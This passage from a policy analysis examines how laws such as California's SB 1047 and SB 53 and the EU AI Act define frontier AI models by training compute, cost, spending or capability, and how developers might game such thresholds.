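The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if it was trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to show "similar or greater performance" to a 10^26 model of 2024 on common benchmarks. The second test guarded against missing equally capable models as algorithms improved. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, as estimated earlier, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would match the 2024 standard after eighteen months,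 and the May text would have covered it.

But the standard was hard to apply. Heim and Koessler write that as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers might therefore have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one, whose benchmark scores they could only forecast.

The standard also stayed fixed at the 2024 level. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a concern that the clause would gradually catch smaller models. By 2030, a model that matched the best of 2024 might be ordinary. Whether the clause should still cover it depends on what makes a model dangerous. A particular ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, may be just as dangerous when it is common, unless society's defences improve. But if the danger comes from abilities that are new and poorly understood, the clause should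 no longer cover an ordinary model.

It was also unclear whether the clause depended on a model's performance or only on its training compute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, which analyzes an early version of the bill, describes the second route as covering models one can reasonably expect to perform similarly. Under the text that passed, the test was what one could expect from the quantity of compute used in training. A developer whose model did well because it ran longer on each answer could have argued that no one would have expected such results from its training compute alone.

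The final version of SB 1047 covered a new model only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The cost condition guarded against covering too many models as chips became cheaper. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill, presented the cost condition as a reassurance because only the legislature could change the dollar figure. A state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027.

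The compute and cost conditions were almost perfectly correlated, because the cost of a training run is its compute multiplied by the market price. On any given day, only the higher threshold would have mattered. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost threshold would already have been the higher one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the cost of 10^26 operations above $100 million in 2024, in which case the cost condition made no difference at first. Either way, the cost condition would have mattered more as prices fell. If Heim and Koessler's price halved twice, a developer could have used 5.7 × 10^26 operations without being covered.

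The agency could have raised the compute threshold, but because of the cost floor, lowering it would have had little or no effect. The Assembly committee thought a 10^25 model might one day be able to cause the catastrophic harms the bill addressed, and wanted the agency to be able to respond. But such a model would cost about $7 million to train, far below the floor. The committee recognised that the legislature might have to lower the floor if cheap models proved dangerous.

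The final text also covered modified models. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible, which the committee doubted was workable. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. The committee estimated that those examples would total roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the training data. A user could therefore alter a model substantially while staying far below the fine-tuning threshold.

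### Four models under four definitions

The table shows how the definitions would apply to four hypothetical general-purpose models, all sold in the EU and California, if SB 1047 had become law. It uses Heim and Koessler's price.

| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and capable: 3 × 10^26 operations, developer earns $5 billion | Covered | Covered, with heavier duties | Covered | Covered, since the compute cost $210 million |
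| Efficient and capable: 3 × 10^25 operations, as good as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered, with little chance of rebuttal | Not covered | Covered on expected performance | Not covered |
| Large and weak: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, developer earns $20 million | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Covered, basic duties only | Covered | Not covered, since the compute cost $84 million |
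| Undisclosed compute: somewhere from 8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations, good test scores | FALLBACK DECIDES: the Commission can designate it | No fallback rule; probably not covered | No fallback rule; test scores may be enough | No fallback rule; probably not covered |

Only the large and capable model is treated the same under every rule. The efficient model is the most worrying case, because SB 53, which is in force, does not cover it. OpenAI released a similar model, o1-mini, in September 2024. It was small but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

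The definitions also treat the weak model differently. In the EU, its developer has a good argument for an exception because the model is far behind the leaders. SB 53 gives the developer lighter duties because it is small. The final SB 1047 exempts the model only because training it cost less than $100 million. If cloud prices were 20% higher, the same training run would cost just over that amount and the law would apply. The May text does not exempt a large model, however poorly it performs.

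Only the EU has a fallback rule that covers the model with undisclosed compute, because the Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII. The May text of SB 1047 had no such rule, but its performance clause might have had a similar effect, because good scores are evidence of substantial training. Under the final text, California would have needed the compute figure to prove either condition. The only fallback in that text applied if an agency failed to issue new thresholds in time.

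### Regulating the company

All of these definitions start from a model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan propose starting from the company. Ball had argued for this earlier in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that a definition based on the company will go out of date more slowly than any technical definition of a frontier model.

Their main argument is that a model's properties don't account for all the danger. An employee might sabotage a company's internal safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a powerful algorithm and use it to train its own models. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A developer might have both a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks sensitive biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Under a law that treated the two models separately, regulators could miss the risk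 of combining them.

A company-based law also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its models, and would also report any important decisions it made between those reports. These duties would not depend on whether a model counted as new.

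They compare this with how American law treats banks and drugs. A pharmaceutical company develops a drug over many years, and the finished product rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does later. A failure inside a bank, by contrast, can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators therefore approve drugs individually but supervise banks as companies. In their view, frontier AI looks more like banking because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring.

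Their illustrative clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Suppose the developers of the four models in the table spend $4 billion, $400 million, $300 million and $1.5 billion a year. The clause would cover the developer of the large and capable model and the developer with undisclosed compute. It would not need the missing compute figure, because spending can be traced through accounts, contracts and investor presentations. But it would miss the developer of the efficient model.

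Spending would also be hard to measure under the clause. It counts work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building a model that can reason across many fields about as well as a typical person, so applying this objective criterion requires an evaluative judgment. The clause also does not say how to divide shared costs. A company that spends $1.6 billion on chips and uses 55% of their capacity to serve customers might report only $720 million in research spending. The law would need a rule for splitting such costs and another for companies that kept no record of the split.

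A developer might also spread its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with such arrangements, for example through tests in banking law that treat companies under common control together. They expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

The California report objects to developer-level thresholds, mainly those based on customary measures such as headcount, by which even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look relatively small. A threshold based on spending on AI research avoids that part of the objection, because it would include the biggest laboratories and leave out a car manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. It deals less well with the report's example of DeepSeek, because such a company may not be among the biggest spenders.

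Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their trigger would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies. A spending test therefore seems more useful as an alternative to a compute test than as an additional requirement. A rule that covers any company meeting either test would catch a big spender that conceals its compute. If a company must meet both tests to be covered, as in Anthropic's framework, a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt if it fell below either threshold.

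They also discuss a hybrid in which training one large model triggers duties for the whole company. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already come close to this, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single frontier model. The hybrid can cover security and internal governance, but it has the same weaknesses as the compute threshold that triggers it.

### Adding the criteria into a score

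A law can also combine several criteria into one score by giving each a weight and adding them up. The Basel Committee uses this method to identify global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It gives equal weight to a bank's size, its links to other financial institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. In each category, it measures the bank's share of the total for a large sample of banks, and the average of these shares is the bank's score. A bank that scores at least 1.3% must hold extra capital, and higher scores bring higher requirements. Supervisors can also use their judgment to add a bank with a lower score to the list.

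A similar score for AI might give equal weight to training compute, general ability, hacking ability and number of users, each scored from 0 to 100 relative to the leading model. Suppose the law covers any model with an average of at least 50. The efficient model might score 10 for compute, 95 for general ability, 90 for hacking and 20 for users, an average of about 54, so the law would cover it. A score is also more predictable than Annex XIII, which lists criteria without weights. Duties can rise in steps with the score, so a small measurement error matters less.

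The weights are hard to justify, however. If compute counted for 40% and each of the other criteria for 20%, the efficient model's score would fall to 45 and the law would no longer cover it. No experiment can show which weights are right. A legislature would be making a political decision if it chose them, and an agency might have to defend each one in court, as the American regulators had to defend their reasoning about MetLife.

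Averages can also hide a serious danger. Suppose a specialised model scores 100 for hacking but only 15 for compute, 40 for general ability and 5 for users. Its average is 40, so the law would not cover the best hacking model in the world. The drafters could fix this by also covering any model that scores above 90 for hacking, but the law would then have two criteria joined by "or" instead of a single number.

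A missing figure also needs its own rule. A model might score 60 for general ability, 50 for hacking and 50 for users, while its compute is unknown. Its average is 40 if the missing score counts as zero, 65 if it counts as 100, and 53 if compute is left out, so the fallback rule alone determines whether the law applies.

Another reason the method suits banks better than AI models is that large banks change slowly and publish audited accounts every year. An AI developer planning a training run would not know the model's eventual test scores or number of users, and the model's overall score would also depend on how good rival models turned out to be.

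### A number selects, tests decide

Heim and Koessler prefer to use the criteria one after another. A compute threshold would select the models that deserve attention, and developers would then have to notify the regulator and test those models. The test results would determine which safeguards the law requires. The EPA assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and conducts a thorough study only if it does.

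This is a form of "and", because a model faces the full duties only if it exceeds the threshold and the tests show danger, but here the law can set the threshold low. Suppose a low threshold misses 5% of dangerous models and selects 30% of harmless ones. Of the same 1,000 models, it would select 95 dangerous ones and 270 harmless ones, so developers would test 365 models instead of all 1,000. If the tests miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, the law misses 24 dangerous models in total and covers 27 harmless ones. Requiring two equally strict tests would have missed 36 dangerous models.

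A fallback rule for inconclusive tests can reduce the misses further. Suppose the law covers every selected model unless the tests rule out the danger. If this cuts the tests' misses to 5% but raises their false alarms to 40%, the law would miss about 10 dangerous models and cover 108 harmless ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability triggers a law, developers have a reason not to look for it. Using compute to trigger the duty to test solves this problem, because a developer above the threshold has to test for dangerous abilities regardless of what it expects to find.

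The main objection is that nobody has to test a model the threshold misses. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, the efficient model in the table will never reach the second stage. One remedy is to lower the threshold to 10^25, which is tolerable only if the first-stage duties cost little to meet. Another is to add a second way to qualify, such as a high score on an inexpensive public benchmark. That would resemble the May 2024 text of SB 1047, but with much less at stake, because a high score would lead only to further testing.

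Tests also take time, so a developer could finish training a dangerous model before anyone knew it was dangerous. Heim and Koessler would therefore allow the law to require a few precautions from the start, such as protection against theft, if developers could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. Heim and Koessler see the EU's AI Act as broadly following their design, since a developer can rebut the presumption. But rebuttal is difficult under the Commission's guidelines, and SB 53's definitions have no second stage, so both laws rely more on the compute threshold than Heim and Koessler recommend.

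A second stage also costs money and gives developers another decision to contest, so it isn't always worthwhile. Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold can sometimes determine safeguards directly if it is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. If five models exceed the threshold and full compliance costs $5 million per model, the total is at most $25 million, and testing the models to exempt harmless ones would save little. With 200 models, the total could reach $1 billion, and testing would save much more than it would with five.

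## How can a threshold keep up with the technology?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers train larger models every year, so a threshold that once covered only the leaders comes to cover much of the field. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less training compute, so models as capable as the ones the legislature meant to cover start to fall below the threshold. Lawmakers can respond by letting an agency change the number, adjusting it automatically, tying it to the largest training run or comparing each model with the best ones. Most of these remedies make it harder for a developer to predict whether the law will cover its next model.

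### More models cross the line each year

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The table shows the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
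| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast has three steps. Kumar and Manning first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure averages a detailed outside forecast (3.4-fold) and past growth in training compute (6.3-fold), using weights they describe as subjective. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

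When the researchers applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the intervals contained every actual count. They consider this strong support for the forecast, but they had built the forecasting model with data from the same years, and some of the intervals are wide. For 2023, the method gives 13 to 44 models above 10^24, and the actual number was 19.

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, the figure cited earlier. It starts from investment in the largest training run, unlike Kumar and Manning's projection, but the result is close to their 24. Both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so they could share errors. Epoch's low and high scenarios are 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030, so a regulator that hired for the low scenario could have far too few staff.

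The number of models a law covers could be lower than these forecasts because some developers will never offer their models in the EU or the United States. It could also be higher, because the database omits many less prominent models and neither forecast counts modified versions separately.

Actual counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the current total is probably well above 33. Epoch rates its compute estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The 33 models come from just 12 developers, though, so a regulator would deal with far fewer companies than models.

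### The same ability takes less training

Better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, by the estimate given earlier. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023, when President Biden issued his order, would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

A new training method can quickly change the relationship between compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. New techniques for training models to reason then made the later phase far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques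 let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance.

In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training can get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training, which cuts the total to about a ninth. If compute fell in proportion, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25, which is still above the EU's threshold but far below California's.

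Even some of the best models may therefore fall below the American threshold. Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 by its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 falls above or below the threshold. Epoch lists it at 6.4 × 10^25, but $200 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 at Heim and Koessler's price.

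Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. Developers were increasing compute for later training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, but the EU's counting rules mostly leave experiments out.

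A harder problem is that these thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when it answers. A model can work longer on each question, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses enough extra computation to answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how far below a threshold such a model could be.

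Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU threshold can handle this shift unless regulators stretch the meaning of "cumulative" training computation quite far. Officials can watch a few well-known companies as long as progress depends on huge training runs, but he worries that they may not know where to look if reasoning methods let many more companies build frontier models. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several leading laboratories had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs. His argument is strongest if pre-training really does stop producing worthwhile gains.

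### Should the number rise or fall?

The two kinds of drift need opposite corrections. As with SB 1047's performance clause, the right one depends on what makes a model dangerous. The threshold should rise with the largest models if the concern is unfamiliar abilities, and fall if the concern is a particular ability that is becoming cheaper to produce. Kumar and Manning similarly observe that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute amount of compute or its position relative to the frontier.

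Automatic indexing would raise the threshold under one aim and lower it under the other. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^26 in January 2027. The law could multiply it by five every year to follow the largest models, or halve it every nine months to keep the ability it represents constant.

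| January | Fixed number | Follows the largest models | Follows a constant ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

By 2030, the rising threshold would be about 2,000 times the falling one. The falling threshold would cover more models than the EU's does, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A legislature that wants to catch both new abilities and familiar dangerous ones would do better to combine a rising compute threshold with a capability test than to set a single compute threshold between the two.

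An indexed threshold can also rise faster than the training runs it is meant to cover. Suppose the largest run in January 2027 is 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, and the largest runs double each year while the threshold rises fivefold. By January 2030 the largest run would be 8 × 10^27 operations and the threshold 1.25 × 10^28, so the law would cover no new models. A cautious drafter would choose a lower growth rate than the recent trend, or cap the threshold at some fraction of the largest known run.

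### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

American export controls on supercomputers show how a fixed threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to meet the definition. The Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry.

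Eventually the measure itself, MTOPS, became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". Officials could keep raising the number, but MTOPS no longer identified the right machines. The comparison with AI laws is not exact, because MTOPS measured a machine's speed, while AI laws count the total operations in a training run. Training compute could still fail in the same two stages, first the number and then the measure. So far the debate has mostly been about the number, but reasoning models and computation at the time of use raise doubts about the measure.

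### What each remedy costs in predictability

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer plans a year-long training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The threshold is 10^26 and the largest run to date is 10^27. The table shows what the developer can know before the run starts.

| Design | Is the planned model covered? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Yes | A new statute |
| Number set by an agency | Yes, for now | A new rule during the run |
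| Automatic index, fivefold each January | Yes at first; from 2028 it depends on which date counts | Nothing, once the law fixes the date |
| A tenth of the largest run | Yes, for now | A rival's run above 2 × 10^27 |
| Distance from the best model | Unknown | Its own test results and its rivals' |

#### A number set by an agency

An agency can respond to unforeseen events, but American agencies usually do so slowly. They must publish a proposal, take and answer public comments, publish the final rule, and normally wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If a rule takes eighteen months while the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, those runs will be about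 eleven times as large when the rule takes effect.

Congress can shorten this process or set a deadline for the final rule. An agency can also skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. A faster process helps the regulator but gives developers less warning and outsiders less chance to point out mistakes.

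A statute that lets an agency change the amount of compute in a threshold might not let it switch to another measure, and since Loper Bright, courts give less weight to the agency's own reading of the statute. A very broad power would avoid that problem, but it would leave unelected officials to decide which models to regulate and might exceed constitutional limits on how much lawmaking Congress can delegate.

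#### A line relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steadier. Their median forecast is that from 2025 through 2028, 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Across those years, the 90% intervals reach as low as 6 and as high as 35. With a narrower band of about a factor of three, the median is 6 to 8 models a year.

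This stability largely follows from the assumption that compute will be divided among large and small models in much the same way each year. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest ranged from 7 to 19 a year between 2020 and 2023. Epoch AI used a different method and projected 11 such models in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. In most of these cases, fewer models would still accumulate above a relative threshold than above a fixed one, but a regulator shouldn't count on a constant caseload.

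The main drawback for developers is that a single rival can move the threshold. Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest estimate would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 would have raised it more than ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have gone from well above the threshold to below it.

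The largest model is not always the best, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. An inefficient training run at one company could therefore raise a threshold tied to the largest model and exempt more capable rivals from the law.

Nobody else can calculate a relative threshold, also, if the company with the largest run doesn't disclose its compute. Kumar and Manning's sketch of such a rule suggests a partial solution. The regulator could take the largest run at the start of each three-month period and apply the resulting threshold to models trained in that period. If the law made the published figure binding even when it later proved wrong, developers could rely on it. For runs longer than three months, the law could also fix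 the threshold on the day training begins.

#### Distance from the best model

A threshold that compares a model with the state of the art tracks ability directly, whether that ability comes from more training, better algorithms or longer reasoning. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities this way, but it doesn't specify how far a model must trail the most advanced ones to fall outside the definition.

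A law could measure a model's distance from the best model with a composite score such as Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If that trend continued, a law that covered every model within 14 points of the best would reach models up to about a year behind. The 14-point margin could stay the same when training methods changed, but someone would have to replace benchmarks as models came close to the maximum score on them.

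This design is the least predictable for developers, because a developer can only forecast its own model's score and knows even less about its rivals' next models. It also stops covering a model when a better one appears, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. That is reasonable for duties aimed at unfamiliar abilities, but the arrival of a better model is a poor reason to drop protections against the theft of one that can help build a weapon.

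### When the agency does nothing

A law that leaves a definition to an agency needs a rule for the time before the agency acts. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, the order's own compute thresholds applied, so companies had a usable test from the start. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so it provides little evidence of how well such a definition would have kept up with the technology.

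California's vetoed SB 1047 was more explicit about what would happen if the agency missed its deadline. If the state agency had not adopted new compute thresholds by January 2027, the bill's original definition would have remained in force until it did. The agency could have changed only the numbers, while the executive order let Commerce choose entirely different technical conditions. Only Commerce, therefore, could have switched to another measure if training compute had stopped being a useful one.

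Both placeholders prevent a gap in the law, but the old number can still become outdated, and it stays in place indefinitely if the agency never acts. Smaller developers will press the agency to raise a low number, but developers of efficient models have a strong incentive not to ask for a change if the number is high.

A drafter could instead make the number change by default:

> By 1 October each year, the agency shall set the compute threshold for the following year. If it does not, the threshold for that year is twice the current one.

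Developers would know the threshold three months ahead and the default much earlier. The agency would have to make a decision to keep the threshold unchanged. Whether the threshold doubles or halves by default is a political choice, since doubling gives companies a reason to obstruct the agency, while halving would give them a reason to want it to act.

SB 53 contains a weaker safeguard. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend any changes to the legislature, but only a new statute can change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting a federal official raise its thresholds, but the official could not lower them if efficient models became dangerous.

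The EU's Article 51(3) has the opposite weakness. In the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms and more efficient hardware are listed as examples of what might require a change. The Commission can therefore change the number without a new law, but the article sets no date for a review. A member state could in principle sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to show that a change had become necessary, and the two kinds of drift could be used to argue for either a higher or a lower number.

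### The EU's unrevised threshold

Pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported revising it, along with giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules because it could change the threshold on its own.

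The evidence was available by October 2025, when the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies on how the Act classifies general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Their subjects included the compute threshold, safety benchmarks and how to identify high-impact capabilities.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. The same note gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. This puts the quicker task first, but changing the number alone would not address models that need little training compute.

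By April, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, described it as a product of 2023 technology and reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The threshold was still unchanged in August, when the Commission's power to fine developers took effect.

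The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July incorporates the amendments. The Omnibus does not appear to have changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 operations in early December, when the Commission described it as under review.

Epoch's list gives some idea of which models a higher threshold would leave out. The only models on it from an EU company are two by the French developer Mistral, with estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. Both would fall below a threshold of 3 × 10^25, which may help explain France's position. If the threshold were 10^26, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above it, out of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

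Such a change would not necessarily free the other 23 models from the Act's systemic-risk duties, but it would leave more of the capable models below the threshold, where the Commission has to find them itself. If the Commission raises the threshold, it should therefore use the same delegated act to add benchmarks that can identify the efficient models that fall below it.

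## How can a threshold be gamed, and what makes that harder?

To avoid the duties that apply above a threshold, a developer can train a smaller model, rearrange its work to lower the count without lowering the risk, or report a false figure. Studies of French employers and American banks show that companies do respond to thresholds, and the French case suggests that when companies appear to stay below one, the cause can be mostly misreporting. The same could happen under AI laws, which rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

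### Restraint, rearrangement and misreporting

Suppose a law has a threshold of 10^26 operations and a developer is planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^26. The developer could cut the run to 9 × 10^25 and accept a slightly weaker model. The legislature might be content with that, as it is when drivers slow to the speed limit, although the smaller model would be only a little less risky. The developer could instead move part of the work into activities the law doesn't count, and end up with much the same model. Or it could carry out the original plan and falsely report 9 × 10^25.

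Goodhart's law applies when developers rearrange their work to stay below a threshold. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, partly because developers have no reason to keep the compute count low for its own sake. Once the count triggers legal duties, developers near the threshold benefit from methods that improve a model without raising the count, and compute becomes a worse guide to capability. Misreporting is a different problem, because the true count is as informative as before and the remedy is to check it. Better algorithms also make compute a worse guide to capability, but developers would adopt them without any law.

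*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies might find "creative ways" to account for their compute, or might move it to countries with weaker rules. It gives no example of a developer that has done either. The best measurements of gaming come from other fields.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council (a body of elected staff representatives), form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied how firms respond, using tax data from 1995 to 2007. The data cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and the main analysis uses about 200,000 of them, all manufacturers.

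The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. The French data showed a bulge just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer large firms than the pattern among small ones would predict. Garicano and colleagues inferred from the size of this distortion that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

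But firms had declared their own size in those tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from individual employees' payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

They then compared the two figures for each firm. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Many of the errors must be innocent, since about half of the firms under-declared even when well below 50 employees. But carelessness doesn't explain the jump at the threshold, or why under-declaring by one employee became more common at 50 employees, by two at 51, and so on.

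Under-reporting their size seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from around 25% to 60% once their declared size passed 49. The law used a different headcount, which was hard to calculate and not public, so a union looking for firms without a council had only the declared number. Tax inspectors paid little attention to that number because it did not affect the tax bill. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) adds that, in practice, there were no penalties for a false declaration.

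The payroll records also came from employers, but they were much more reliable. Employers could be fined heavily for errors, certified software produced the files, and employees' pensions depended on them. Self-reporting can therefore work when false figures are penalized and somebody else relies on the true ones.

Garicano and colleagues had also noticed a smaller jump in payroll data. They argued that their cost estimate still held because it rests mainly on the shortage of larger firms, not on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues also compared firms on either side of the threshold and followed firms that had under-declared, and concluded that the threshold may have had only limited effects on growth. Their evidence on the spike is stronger, because they kept the definition of size constant and changed only the data source.

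### American banks near their asset thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act originally imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further duties on those above $50 billion. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, lists what changed at the lower threshold: examinations by the consumer finance regulator, annual stress tests, and caps on the fees a bank earns from card payments. The post also offers some early evidence to support the many anecdotes of banks staying below $10 billion or waiting to cross it with a big merger.

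A bank that limits its growth to stay below a threshold reveals roughly what the duties above it would cost. Suppose a bank earns 1% a year on its assets and stops at $9.9 billion to avoid a $10 billion threshold, when it could have grown to $10.3 billion. It gives up about $4 million a year, so it must expect the duties to cost at least that much. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) applied this reasoning to the whole distribution of bank sizes, using 19 years of bank reports, according to Columbia Business School. It estimated that the duties cost a bank with $50 billion in assets 0.52% of annual profits, or $4.16 million a year. The version published in 2023 again calls the costs substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. A legislature should therefore be cautious about AI developers' estimates of what a threshold would cost them.

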